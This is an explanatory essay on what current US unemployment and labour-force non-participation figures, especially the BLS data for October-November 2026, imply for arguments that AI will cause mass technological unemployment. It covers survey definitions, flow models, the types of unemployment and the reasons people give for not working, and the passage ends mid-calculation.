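# What existing unemployment and non-participation say about jobs under AI

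## What is the argument, and who counts as out of work?

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over work faster than the people who did it can find other work. The worry is old. Elrod (2018), in the magazine *Dissent*, likened fears at the time of rising unemployment and falling participation in work to those of the 1960s. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry, and one argument starts from people who already have no job. Rich countries produce far more per hour of work than they did two centuries ago, yet a great many of their adults still have no paid work. According to this argument, if earlier gains in productivity did not bring those people jobs, gains from AI won't either, and the people who lose their jobs to AI will join them.

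Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Rich economies have had large gains in productivity.
2. Many adults in those economies still have no paid work.
3. So gains in productivity do not lead to paid work for everyone.
4. AI will bring more gains of the same kind, and will displace some people who now have jobs (that is, machines will take over their jobs or tasks).
5. So the gains from AI will not employ the people now out of work, or the people AI displaces.

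Hardly anyone disputes the claim about past productivity. The problem is inferring what productivity does from the fact that many adults have no paid work. A retired teacher has no paid work, but that is not evidence about whether growth creates jobs for people who want them. The argument depends on there being people who want work and cannot get it despite growth, and on AI resembling earlier machines. Many people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment do so because they think it will be unlike anything before it, so the effects of looms and tractors give them only limited support.

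The standard reply among economists is that higher productivity makes goods cheaper and incomes higher, and that people spend the difference on other things, which creates work for the people machines replaced. On this view, people now out of work are jobless for reasons other than automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated the reply in 2013 in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, 30 units make ten of each. When automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units make fifteen of each and nobody is idle.

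History fits the toy example fairly well. Yudkowsky points out that farming went from employing 95% of the population to 2% without leaving the other 93% unemployed. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* recently restated the same view, but a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it is not disinterested. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the reply could fail if machines came to do every task more cheaply than people, as happened with working horses.

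### Three versions of the argument

People cite today's jobless adults to make at least three different arguments about jobs under AI, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The mildest claim is that growth never employs everyone, which is true. Even in good years some people are between jobs, and others lack the skills or live in the wrong place for the jobs on offer. In bad years there is too little spending to employ everybody. To draw a conclusion about AI from this, a defender would have to show that the people left without work want jobs, and that their number grows as machines displace more workers. If 4% of the labour force is unemployed both before and after a wave of automation, either the economy has absorbed as many people as the machines displaced or some of them have stopped looking for work, and the unemployment rate alone is not enough to establish which.

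Another claim is that displaced people eventually find new jobs in theory, but the process that moves them works badly. Yudkowsky suspected this in 2013, when jobs lost in the 2008 recession were slow to return, and wrote that something had gone wrong with the "engine of reemployment". He thought monetary policy, licensing rules and the legal risks of hiring were likelier causes than automation, which had gone on for centuries and so could not easily explain a sudden change. But if re-employment is weak for any reason, a job lost to AI would be as hard to replace as any other.

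A 2019 article from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, concluded that once companies automate, "there is no going back." As evidence, it cited US labour force participation, which stood at 66% in October 2008 and had not returned to that level after the longest expansion on record. Participation is a poor test of this claim because it also falls when a large generation retires. A better test would follow displaced workers for years, compare them with similar people who kept their jobs, and check whether the gap between the groups closes when spending recovers.

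The boldest claim is that technological unemployment already exists but official statistics count it as retirement, disability or keeping house. A column in MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, interpreted low participation among people in mid-career as a sign that many had stopped looking for work. To prove that machines are responsible, one would have to show that people outside the labour force would be working without them.

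Lerch (2020), in *Robots and Non-participation in the US*, compared local labour markets that adopted industrial robots at different rates, using differences in adoption that did not stem from local conditions. He found that one additional robot drives two workers out of the labour force on average. This is close to the right kind of evidence because it ties departures to robots in particular places. But the comparison leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created elsewhere in the country, and it does not show how many of today's non-participants left because of robots.

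The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2019), saw no link between technology and participation in the national record. Technology advanced throughout the postwar period, while participation was roughly flat from 1948 to 1965, rose until 1999 and fell from 2000 to 2015. He thinks women's entry into paid work explains most of the rise and ageing most of the fall. This is a good objection to attributing the national trend to automation, but a weaker one to Lerch, because two large demographic changes could easily hide a smaller effect of machines.

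### How official surveys sort adults

All three claims depend on who the people without work are, so the rules for counting them matter. The U.S. figures come from the Current Population Survey, for which Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households each month on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Interviewers ask what each person did in one particular week, not whether the person is unemployed. A computer then assigns everyone aged 16 or over to one of three groups.

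Interviewers always ask first about work for pay or profit. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people are employed if they did at least one hour of such work, were temporarily away from a job because of illness, holiday or a strike, or worked at least fifteen hours unpaid in a family business. People without a job are unemployed if they were available for work that week and had made at least one active effort to find a job in the past four weeks, such as sending an application or contacting an employer. Workers on temporary layoff who expect to be called back are also unemployed, whether or not they are looking. Everyone else is outside the labour force, which economists call non-participation.

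The worked examples in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* include some surprising classifications. A student who applies in April for summer jobs counts as outside the labour force, because she could not start work yet. A woman who loses her job on the Wednesday of the survey week counts as employed, because she worked until then. Someone who only reads job adverts is outside the labour force, because reading an advert cannot by itself produce an offer.

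The official unemployment rate does not depend on claims for unemployment benefit, although many people believe that it counts only claimants. Other countries use much the same test. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *ILO Unemployed* applies the same three conditions to people aged 15 to 74 (no job, an active search in the past four weeks, available for work), following the recommendations of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour.

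Three ratios follow from the sorting:

- participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population
- employment rate = employed ÷ adult population
- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

The unemployment rate has a different denominator from the other two, which causes a lot of confusion. In October 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.1%. If a million unemployed people had then given up looking, the rate would have dropped to 3.6% without anyone finding a job. The participation rate would have slipped from 61.9% to 61.6%, and the employment rate would have stayed at 59.3%. Something similar happened a month later. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the rate fell in a month when employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, part of a fall of 1 million over the year.

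The employment rate avoids that problem, but it falls when more people retire or stay longer in education, even if the job market has not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Employment-Population Ratio* (2015) found that both trends lowered the US rate after the 2008 recession but did not fully explain its slow recovery. Economists therefore often look only at people of prime age, 25 to 54. The CEPR, a Washington research centre, explains that most people in that range have finished school and are too young to retire.

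### The count for October 2026

These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 6 November. "Adults" here means civilians aged 16 or over who do not live in an institution, which excludes people in prisons and nursing homes.

| Status in October 2026 | Millions | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 275.7 | 100% |
| Employed | 163.6 | 59.3% |
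| Unemployed | 7.1 | 2.6% |
| Outside the labour force | 105.0 | 38.1% |
| – of whom want a job | 6.0 | 2.2% |
| – of whom also looked in the past year and could start now | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| – of whom discouraged | 0.4 | 0.2% |

Adding the unemployed to those outside the labour force gives 112.1 million adults without work, or two in every five, which is why the premise about jobless adults looks so strong. About 12% of them, or 13.1 million, want a job. They are the 7.1 million unemployed and the 6.0 million people outside the labour force who told interviewers they would like one. The other 99 million did not report wanting a job. Age explains much of this, since about 53 million of the people outside the labour force are 65 or over and another 11 million are teenagers.

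Even 13.1 million may overstate how many people are out of work. Of the 6.0 million who want a job but are outside the labour force, only 1.6 million had looked for work in the past year and could have started a job that week. Adding them to the unemployed gives 8.7 million. Discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them, number 448,000. That is fewer than one in 200 people outside the labour force, and the estimate rests on roughly 180 respondents in a survey of about 110,000 people. By their own account, then, very few non-participants have given up looking in this sense.

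People can be unemployed without having lost a job. In October, 1.7 million of the unemployed were permanent job losers, while 3.1 million were entering the labour force for the first time or returning to it.

There are reasons to think 13 million is too low, though. Whether people want a job depends on what jobs there are. Interviewers ask whether a person currently wants a job, full or part time, without mentioning the wage, and someone who has had no decent prospects for years may have stopped wanting one. In *Technological Unemployment*, a 2018 review of the evidence on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a 53-year-old factory worker with a bad back whose plant closes. The man settles into early retirement, a training course or life as a stay-at-home father rather than take painful work at half the pay. The survey would record him as retired, studying or looking after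 family, and nothing in the monthly count would connect him with the closed plant. For some respondents, the BLS also infers whether they want a job from their other answers.

Nobody knows how much this matters, but the arithmetic puts some limits on it. Suppose one in ten of the 99 million would take a reasonable job if offered one. The number who want work would rise from 13 million to 23 million. That would be a very large correction, but about four in five adults without work would still not want a job.

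The wording of a question can also move people between groups. Until 1994 interviewers asked men whether they had done any work for pay, and asked women whether they had been "keeping house or something else". Many women who were looking for jobs answered that they were keeping house. When the BLS asked both sexes the same question, the unemployment rate among women rose by half a percentage point, adding more than a quarter of a million people to the official count of the unemployed, according to Lumen Learning's *Measuring Unemployment*.

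Finally, some employed people are short of work. In October 4.8 million people worked part time because their employer had cut their hours or because they could not find a full-time job. Together with the 13.1 million, that makes about 18 million adults who wanted more work than they had. The BLS's broader rate, U-6, includes involuntary part-timers and everyone who wants a job, could start now and has looked in the past year. It was 7.9% in October, nearly double the headline rate. The ILO uses a similar concept, "labour underutilization", for the unmet need for employment among people inside and outside the labour force. Neither measure counts a machinist who loses a skilled job and takes a full-time one at half the wage, so if automation mostly pushes people into worse jobs, counting who has work will not show it.

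## Why are there unemployed people when employers are hiring?

US employers had 7.7 million unfilled jobs at the end of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). In the same month 7.1 million people were unemployed, so there were enough openings for all of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *There was 1.0 unemployed person per job opening in May 2026* (2026) shows that the number of unemployed people per opening stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 from January 2025 onwards.

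Economists divide unemployment by cause. Frictional unemployment exists because it takes time to match workers with vacancies. Structural unemployment exists because job seekers' skills, location or acceptable wage do not fit the jobs on offer. Demand-driven unemployment exists because total spending is too low for employers to hire everyone willing to work at current wages. All three can exist at once, and each affects the argument about AI differently.

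### Frictional unemployment

A nurse might quit her job in Ohio because her husband has found work in Texas. Hospitals there want nurses with her skills, but she needs six weeks to move, apply, interview and compare offers. If she is surveyed during that time, she is counted as unemployed. The wait has some use, because she may find a job she keeps for longer if she turns down the first offer.

A small model gives an idea of how much unemployment this can produce. Suppose the labour force has a fixed size. Each month a share *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force flows into unemployment every month and *fu* flows out. The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal:

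*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, so *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If 1.5% of workers lose or leave their jobs each month (*s*) and 35% of unemployed people find one (*f*), the unemployment rate settles at 1.5 / 36.5, or 4.1%. The average spell of unemployment lasts 1/*f* months, or a little under three. In a labour force of 170 million, about 7 million people would be unemployed on any given day, even though about 2.4 million would find jobs every month and fewer than 1% of those who become unemployed would still be looking after a year.

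| Monthly job loss (*s*) | Monthly job finding (*f*) | Unemployment rate | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 35% | 4.1% | 2.9 months |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 5.0 months |
| 0.75% | 17.5% | 4.1% | 5.7 months |
| 3.0% | 35% | 7.9% | 2.9 months |
| 1.5% | 4.5% | 25% | 22 months |

If people take longer to find work, unemployment rises to 7.0% even if no more people lose their jobs. If job loss and job finding both halve, unemployment stays at 4.1%, but unemployed people spend twice as long looking for work. This resembles the US job market of 2026, which Heather Long, chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, called "low hire, low fire" (Rainey).

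The model leaves out the large moves into and out of the labour force. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million people went from employment to unemployment in October (0.96% of the employed) and 1.87 million went the other way (26.2% of the unemployed). Those two rates alone give an unemployment rate of 3.5%, compared with the actual rate of 4.1%. That month, 1.56 million unemployed people also left the labour force, and 5.0 million people went straight from outside it into a job. Some of these recorded moves probably occur only because people answer the same questions differently from one month to the next.

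Of the people who left non-participation in October, 26% became unemployed and 74% went into jobs. If people who leave the labour force later return in the same proportions, some of the employed people who drop out will end up unemployed, and most of the unemployed people who drop out will end up in jobs. Including these moves raises the effective job-loss rate to 1.75% and the effective job-finding rate to 42.4%, which gives an unemployment rate of 4.0%, close to the actual rate.

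Frictional unemployment would exist even with two vacancies for every job seeker, so it is not evidence of a limit on the number of jobs. The formula is more useful for working out what mass unemployment would require. If AI doubled the rate of job loss and people found new jobs as quickly as before, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to 7.9%, a level typical of a bad recession but far from the end of work. To reach 25% with job loss unchanged, the average search would have to last nearly two years. So the argument about AI depends much more on whether displaced people can still find work than on how many people AI displaces.

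### Structural unemployment

By November, US insurers had cut employment for thirteen months in a row, according to Glassdoor's chief economist, cited in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Hospitals added 16,000 jobs in October, and home health care added 11,000. A claims handler who loses her job at fifty cannot take a nursing vacancy without years of training. She could probably become a home health aide after a short course, but she may not be willing to do heavier work for much less money. She can therefore stay unemployed while these employers are hiring, and waiting will not by itself solve the problem.

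Distance has a similar effect. A vacancy three states away is of little use to someone who shares custody of a child or cannot sell a house, and many occupational licences do not carry over between states. (Licensing was one of Yudkowsky's suspects for the weak re-employment he saw in 2013.)

Wage floors can also keep people out of work. Suppose a person's work would bring in $12 an hour for an employer and the legal minimum is $15. Nobody will hire that person, however many vacancies there are. A union pay scale has the same effect, and so does a person's own reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept. Economists have argued for decades about how many jobs minimum wages eliminate, partly because an employer with few competitors may pay people less than their work brings in, and can then afford a higher minimum without cutting staff. A $15 floor affects only the bottom of the pay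 scale, since the average private-sector wage was $38 an hour in October.

Employers may also treat a long spell of unemployment as a bad sign in itself. Guy Berger, who writes a newsletter on the labour market, states in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)* (2026) that employers discriminate against the long-term unemployed, which keeps them out of work for longer. He offers no study in support. The chance of finding a job would also fall as a spell goes on if the people employers want most found jobs first, because those still unemployed after six months would have had a harder time from the start. In that case, the length of the spell does no harm of its own. If Berger is right, a plant closure or a recession can do lasting damage to people who were employable beforehand.

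This is the only kind of unemployment that even partly supports the argument about AI. It shows that a growing economy with plenty of vacancies can leave particular people without work for a long time, so a claims handler displaced by software may not end up in one of the new jobs. It does not show that there are too few jobs, because the nursing vacancy exists and a younger person can train for it.

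The wage-floor case is the most worrying one for the future. If a machine can do a task for the equivalent of $5 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it. If machines became that cheap at nearly everything people can do, the most an employer would pay might fall below the legal minimum or below what people would accept, and retraining would not help. Today's structural unemployment is different because most of the mismatch is between people and jobs that still need a human.

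### Demand-driven unemployment

In the recession that began at the end of 2007, millions of Americans lost jobs they had been doing well. A welder at a car-parts plant in early 2009 might have had the same skills as a year earlier, lived in the same town and been willing to work for the same pay, yet lost his job because frightened households had stopped buying cars. He might then stop eating out, and the restaurant might let a waiter go. Job losses spread this way because one person's spending is another person's income. Vacancies also fell, so if the welder searched harder and got one of the few openings left, he would usually be taking it from somebody else.

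When there are too many apples, their price drops until somebody buys them. Wages don't fall far enough for employers to hire everyone, partly because employers very rarely cut pay in cash terms. Staff resent pay cuts, and the best leave first because they have other offers. Many managers would sooner dismiss a tenth of the workforce than cut everyone's pay by a tenth, because the people who resent the decision are then gone. Some firms deliberately pay above the going rate to keep staff, and contracts often fix pay for a year or more.

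An unemployed welder who offers to do a job for 20% less than the man who has it seldom gets hired. A new hire needs time to learn how the plant works, and the existing welders are unlikely to teach somebody who is undercutting them.

Even if wages did fall, employment might not recover. A single firm that cuts wages can lower its prices and win customers from its rivals. When every firm does so, customers have less money, but their mortgages and car loans are as large as before. Lower wages and prices raise employment only if they increase total spending, which happens mainly because lower prices allow lower interest rates. A central bank can cut interest rates without waiting for years of falling pay.

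Inflation avoids part of the problem because it lowers the real cost of labour without cutting anyone's nominal pay. According to Rainey, US hourly wages were 3.0% higher in November 2026 than a year earlier, while prices were about 3.7% higher. An average hour's pay therefore bought roughly 0.7% less, a reduction few workers would have accepted as an open pay cut.

The remedy for demand-driven unemployment is monetary and fiscal policy. If the central bank or the government restores spending, the plant can rehire the welder without changing its machines. So this kind of unemployment is not evidence that machines have left too little work for people. But its effects can outlast the recession, which economists call hysteresis.

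### How economists tell the kinds apart

Economists can't rely on asking people which kind of unemployment they are in. A welder may not know whether his plant closed because it lacked customers or because a rival had better robots. So economists look at how unemployment changes along with vacancies, pay, prices and how long people stay unemployed.

The Beveridge curve, the best-known comparison of job openings and unemployment, plots one against the other. It usually slopes downward, with fewer openings when unemployment is high, according to GlobeSt's *A hidden labor market indicator points to rising job risks* (2026).

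The flow formula helps to explain how the curve distinguishes a slump from worse matching between people and jobs. A common assumption is that the job-finding rate rises with the square root of the number of openings per unemployed person. Say the rate is 35% when there is one opening per unemployed person, which gives unemployment of 4.1%. Now suppose the rate drops to 20%, which raises unemployment to 7.0%. If the cause is a fall in spending, there must now be only about a third of an opening per unemployed person, and openings equal 2.3% of the labour force. If the cause is worse matching, there can still be one opening per unemployed person, and openings equal 7.0% of the labour force. Unemployment is the same in both cases, but there are three times as many vacancies when matching is worse. In a slump the economy moves along the curve, and when matching gets worse the whole curve shifts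 outward.

In practice the curve is harder to interpret, because shifts in it do not by themselves show what caused them, as Dror Poleg cautions in *Job Openings vs. Unemployment*. Vacancy figures can also mislead, because an advert costs little and an employer can leave one up without being in any hurry to hire. The curve is not much good for forecasting either. In January 2026 GlobeSt took a year of falling openings as a sign that the economy might be moving towards higher unemployment and even a recession, but unemployment fell from 4.4% in December 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026.

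Pay and prices give other clues. Employers who cannot find staff bid up wages, and if spending runs ahead of what the economy can produce, inflation rises. Weak spending slows both wage growth and inflation. When unemployment is structural, wages can rise quickly in trades that are short of workers while many people elsewhere remain jobless. But higher oil prices or tariffs can also push inflation up, so high inflation does not prove that workers are scarce.

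Finally, the length of unemployment spells helps distinguish the types. Frictional spells are short, structural spells are long, and demand-driven spells begin short and lengthen as a slump goes on. In the last big recession, according to Berger, the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks peaked at the beginning of 2009, while the number out of work for 27 weeks or more peaked in April 2010. Someone looking only at long spells in 2010 might have mistaken the after-effects of a slump for a structural problem.

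### The United States in late 2026

By these tests, lack of spending explains rather little of US unemployment in late 2026. There was about one opening for each unemployed person. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the job openings rate reached 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024, though well below the March 2022 peak of 7.5%. Employers were laying off or dismissing only 1% of their staff each month. Inflation was 3.7%, far higher than one would expect in an economy short of customers.

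Wages fit this picture less well. Carbonaro reported that they grew 3.0% over the year, the slowest rate since May 2021, and employers desperate for staff would presumably have paid more. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts wage growth over the latest three months at an annual rate of 3.65%. Some people with jobs were also working fewer hours than they wanted. Of the 4.8 million involuntary part-timers in October, 3.3 million were on short hours because business was slow, 356,000 more than in September.

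Unemployed workers and job openings seem to be matched slightly less well than in the 2010s. Poleg, in *The Beveridge curve remains outward-shifted*, fitted a curve to monthly data from 2010 to 2019 and found that the openings rate since 2023 has been about 0.4 points above it on average. Berger (2026), in *JOLTS Preview (September)*, estimates that higher unemployment accounts for only 0.1 point of the weakness in the hiring rate since spring 2023, and that another 0.4 to 0.5 points have no clear link to the business cycle. He hesitates to call that part structural, and he is probably right, because hiring also falls when fewer people quit and employers have fewer posts to refill, even if workers' skills are as suitable as before.

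The October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics on how long people had been unemployed are as follows.

| Time unemployed, October 2026 | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 weeks | 2.17 | 30.5% |
| 5 to 14 weeks | 1.74 | 24.4% |
| 15 to 26 weeks | 1.24 | 17.5% |
| 27 weeks or more | 1.96 | 27.6% |

More than half had been unemployed for under 15 weeks, as one would expect if much of the total is frictional. About 52% of unemployed people in September were still unemployed in October. If everybody had the same chance of leaving unemployment, only about 2% would be past 27 weeks at any one time, but the actual share was 27.6% (last row). Some people drop out of the labour force for a month and then report their whole time without work when they return, but the gap is far too large for that to be the only reason. The unemployed include many people who leave unemployment quickly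 and a smaller group who seldom do.

A count on a single day also makes long-term unemployment look more common than it is. Imagine a town where twelve people are unemployed for one month each, one after another, and a thirteenth is unemployed all year. On any day, two people are out of work. In a December count, half of the unemployed are long-term cases, but only one in thirteen of the people unemployed that year had a long spell.

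The long-term share of unemployment rose from about 21% in early 2025 to 26.0% in December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026), and to 28.0% by November 2026. Berger considers this a false alarm, because short-term unemployment has fallen, which makes the long-term jobless a larger part of a smaller total. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-12. Unemployed people by duration of unemployment* (2026), the number unemployed for less than 15 weeks fell from 4.6 million to 4.1 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while the number unemployed for longer stayed at 3.1 million. Berger is right that the job market did not get worse, but a year of falling unemployment did not help the people who had been out of work longest. That could be the usual delay, as in 2010, or structural unemployment, and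 only another year or two of low unemployment would show which.

Long spells are also more common in some groups than in others. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A-36. Unemployed people by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* (2026), the median spell in October was 7 weeks for teenagers and 17 weeks for people aged 45 to 54. It was 22 weeks for Black men and 13 weeks for White men.

The reasons for unemployment come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment* (2026).

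| Reason, October 2026 | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job permanently | 1.73 | 24.7% |
| On temporary layoff | 0.77 | 10.9% |
| Finished a temporary job | 0.67 | 9.5% |
| Left a job | 0.77 | 10.9% |
| Returning to the labour force | 2.30 | 32.8% |
| Looking for a first job | 0.78 | 11.1% |

Only a quarter of the unemployed had permanently lost a job, whether through automation, bankruptcy or bad management. The recorded reasons for unemployment do not correspond directly to the three kinds of unemployment. Someone returning to the labour force may be a mother whose youngest child has started school, or a machinist who stopped looking for work three years ago and is trying again. Among job losers, 56.7% of those on temporary layoff in 2025 had been out of work for under five weeks, while 44.3% of those who had lost their jobs permanently had been out for 15 weeks or more, according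 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

A generous guess at structural unemployment would include everyone unemployed for 15 weeks or longer, which is 3.2 million people, or 1.9% of the labour force. Some of them will find work next month, which makes the figure too high, but it also leaves out people who stopped looking because they could not find a job that fits.

In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) attributes November's fall in both jobs and unemployment to a drop in the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. That number used to be about 100,000. With the baby boomers retiring and immigration down sharply, recent estimates run from 77,000 to slightly below zero. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November.

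Like Rainey, Wolfers believes the labour force has been shrinking. Berger disputes this because the BLS adopts new population estimates every January without revising earlier months, which creates an artificial break in the series. An experimental BLS series that removes the break shows the labour force growing by 337,000 over the past year. Either way, Wolfers argues that a country with fewer immigrants needs fewer jobs and also creates fewer, because immigrants spend money as well as earn it. This matters for the argument about AI because it means there is no fixed number of jobs for people or machines to use up.

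### The natural rate

Rainey quoted Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who concluded from the November report that the economy was "either at or very near full employment". To economists, full employment means that unemployment is near its natural rate, not that everyone has a job. Milton Friedman introduced the term "natural rate" in the 1960s for the unemployment that remains when spending is neither too low nor too high, which consists of frictional and structural unemployment. In most models, inflation tends to rise when unemployment is below the natural rate and fall when it is above.

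Nobody can observe the natural rate directly, so economists usually infer it from inflation. A simple version of the relationship is:

inflation = expected inflation − *b* × (unemployment rate − natural rate) + other shocks

*b* seems to be small, which makes estimates of the natural rate imprecise. Suppose it is 0.3 and an economist misjudges the effect of an oil price rise on inflation by half a percentage point. The estimate of the natural rate is then wrong by 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 points. In the United States that is nearly 3 million people, and economists with different estimates would disagree about whether they are out of work because demand is weak or because they are unemployable at current wages. In 2019 unemployment fell to 3.5%, lower than many economists had thought sustainable, and inflation stayed below the central bank's 2% target.

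The word "natural" is also misleading, because the rate changes. Training, housing costs, minimum wages and the age of the workforce all affect it. Fast productivity growth may push it up or down, depending on whether it destroys existing jobs faster than it encourages employers to create new ones.

Hornstein and Kudlyak (2026), in *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976-2024*, estimate the long-run trend in unemployment without using inflation. They divide the population into 44 groups by age, sex and education, and separate each group's trend from its ups and downs over the business cycle. They find that ageing and rising education explain most of the long-run change, and expect the trend rate of unemployment to fall by another 0.4 points over the next two decades. Rising education lowers the trend because people with more education are less likely to be unemployed.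 In October, the unemployment rate among people aged 25 and over was 5.8% for those without a high school diploma and 2.6% for those with a degree. But the trend is an average of past unemployment, so it would count a slump that lasted for decades as normal. The model also has no term for technology, so its forecast depends on a degree protecting people from unemployment as well in 2045 as it does now.

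## Why are so many adults neither working nor looking for work?

In October 2026, about fifteen Americans were outside the labour force for every one who was unemployed. The two in five adults whom people cite as being without work are therefore mostly non-participants, and their reasons for not looking matter a great deal to the argument about AI.

### The reasons people give

The monthly jobs report does not sort all non-participants by reason, but an annual supplement to the same survey does. Interviewers ask everyone who did no work in the previous year for the main reason. In 2022, 94.5 million people neither worked nor looked for work at any time in the year. Their answers, in millions, were:

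| Main reason, 2022 | 16–24 | 25–54 | 55–64 | 65 and over | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 52% |
| Studying | 13.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 16% |
| Ill or disabled | 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 15% |
| Looking after home or family | 1.2 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Other, including could not find work | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3% |
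| All | 16.2 | 20.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 | 94.5 | 100% |

The total is below October's 105 million partly because it leaves out anyone who worked or looked for work at any point in the year, such as a student with a summer job.

Retirement and study accounted for two-thirds of adults neither working nor looking for work. People aged 25 to 54 made up about a fifth. Nearly half of them were looking after a home or family, and nine in ten of those were women. Another 30% were ill or disabled, which was the most common reason among men of that age.

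Very few people said they could not find work. They are counted among the 3 million "other" cases, so they were at most 3% of the total. The method keeps this number down because the table excludes anyone who spent even a few weeks of the year looking for a job.

People also give only one main reason, and the answers do not show how they came to stop working. Scott Alexander's imaginary factory worker with the bad back could truthfully answer that he was ill, or that he had retired. Any job losses hidden in these answers are most likely among the 11.6 million people under 65 who were ill or disabled. Someone with a bad back may manage a desk job but not a warehouse job, so a town with few desk jobs will have more people who are too ill to work than an equally healthy town with more desk jobs.

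### Non-participants who want a job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People not in the labor force by desire and availability for work* (2026) gives more recent figures by age, for October 2026. These figures are not seasonally adjusted, so their totals differ slightly from the adjusted ones.

| Age | Outside the labour force (millions) | Want a job (millions) | Share who want one | Discouraged (millions) |
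|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 17.5 | 1.6 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 25–54 | 21.1 | 2.3 | 11% | 0.23 |
| 55 and over | 66.2 | 1.8 | 3% | 0.12 |
| All | 104.8 | 5.7 | 5% | 0.45 |

Even at prime age, only one non-participant in nine wants a job.

The official count of discouraged workers probably misses some people, because it includes only those who looked for a job in the past year. Of the 5.7 million non-participants who want a job, 3.5 million had not looked for one in that time. The BLS table doesn't give their reasons. If all of them had stopped looking for lack of jobs, there would be 4 million discouraged workers instead of 451,000, which would still be only 4% of non-participants. The true number is surely lower, since 1.3 million of the 3.5 million are 55 or over and many will have other reasons.

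The BLS does give reasons for the 1.6 million people who had looked for work within the past year and could have started a job. Fewer than three in ten were discouraged about their job prospects. Family responsibilities kept 210,000 from looking, study 180,000 and ill health 137,000. Most of the remaining 632,000 had other reasons, such as trouble with childcare or transport.

The Spokesman-Review described two people who lower the participation rate by the same amount. One, named Roberts, gave up looking for work after finding that employers would not hire someone without experience. The other, Glenn Eckard, 63, sold his insurance business in North Carolina and retired early on his investments, Social Security and his wife's pension.

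### The November 2026 jobs report

The latest figures renewed an argument about which of these two people is more typical. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and health care gained 17,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) put the participation rate at 61.8%, down 0.1 points from October.

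Gould, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, wrote in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force and the employment rate had not changed. She also noted that the BLS had lowered its estimates of job growth by 57,000 for September and 21,000 for October.

A single month's data is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in payroll jobs statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000. The household survey, which produces the unemployment and participation rates, has a smaller sample, so its threshold for a change in employment is higher, at about 650,000. November's drop of 178,000 in the labour force is well within sampling error.

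The change over a year is harder to dismiss. The labour force was 171.5 million in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and about 170.5 million a year later. At first sight, a million people seem to have given up on work.

### How unemployment can fall when hiring stalls

Unemployment seldom falls when job growth is weak. Wolfers looked at every quarter since 2000 with job growth as weak as this autumn's and found only one earlier case in which unemployment fell. That fits his view that the economy now needs far fewer new jobs each month to hold unemployment steady.

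The number needed can be worked out roughly. Let *N* be the adult population, Δ*N* the number of adults added each month, *p* the participation rate and *u* the unemployment rate. Let *a* be the amount by which ageing lowers participation each month. The labour force then grows by *p*Δ*N* − *aN*, and the jobs needed are:

jobs needed = (1 − *u*) × (*p*Δ*N* − *aN*)

The BLS estimates that the adult population grew by 128,000 in October. At a participation rate of 61.9%, that adds about 79,000 people to the labour force. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), ageing lowers the participation rate by about 0.02 percentage points a month. With 275.7 million adults, that removes about 55,000 people. The labour force therefore grows by about 24,000, and employing 95.9% of them takes about 23,000 jobs.

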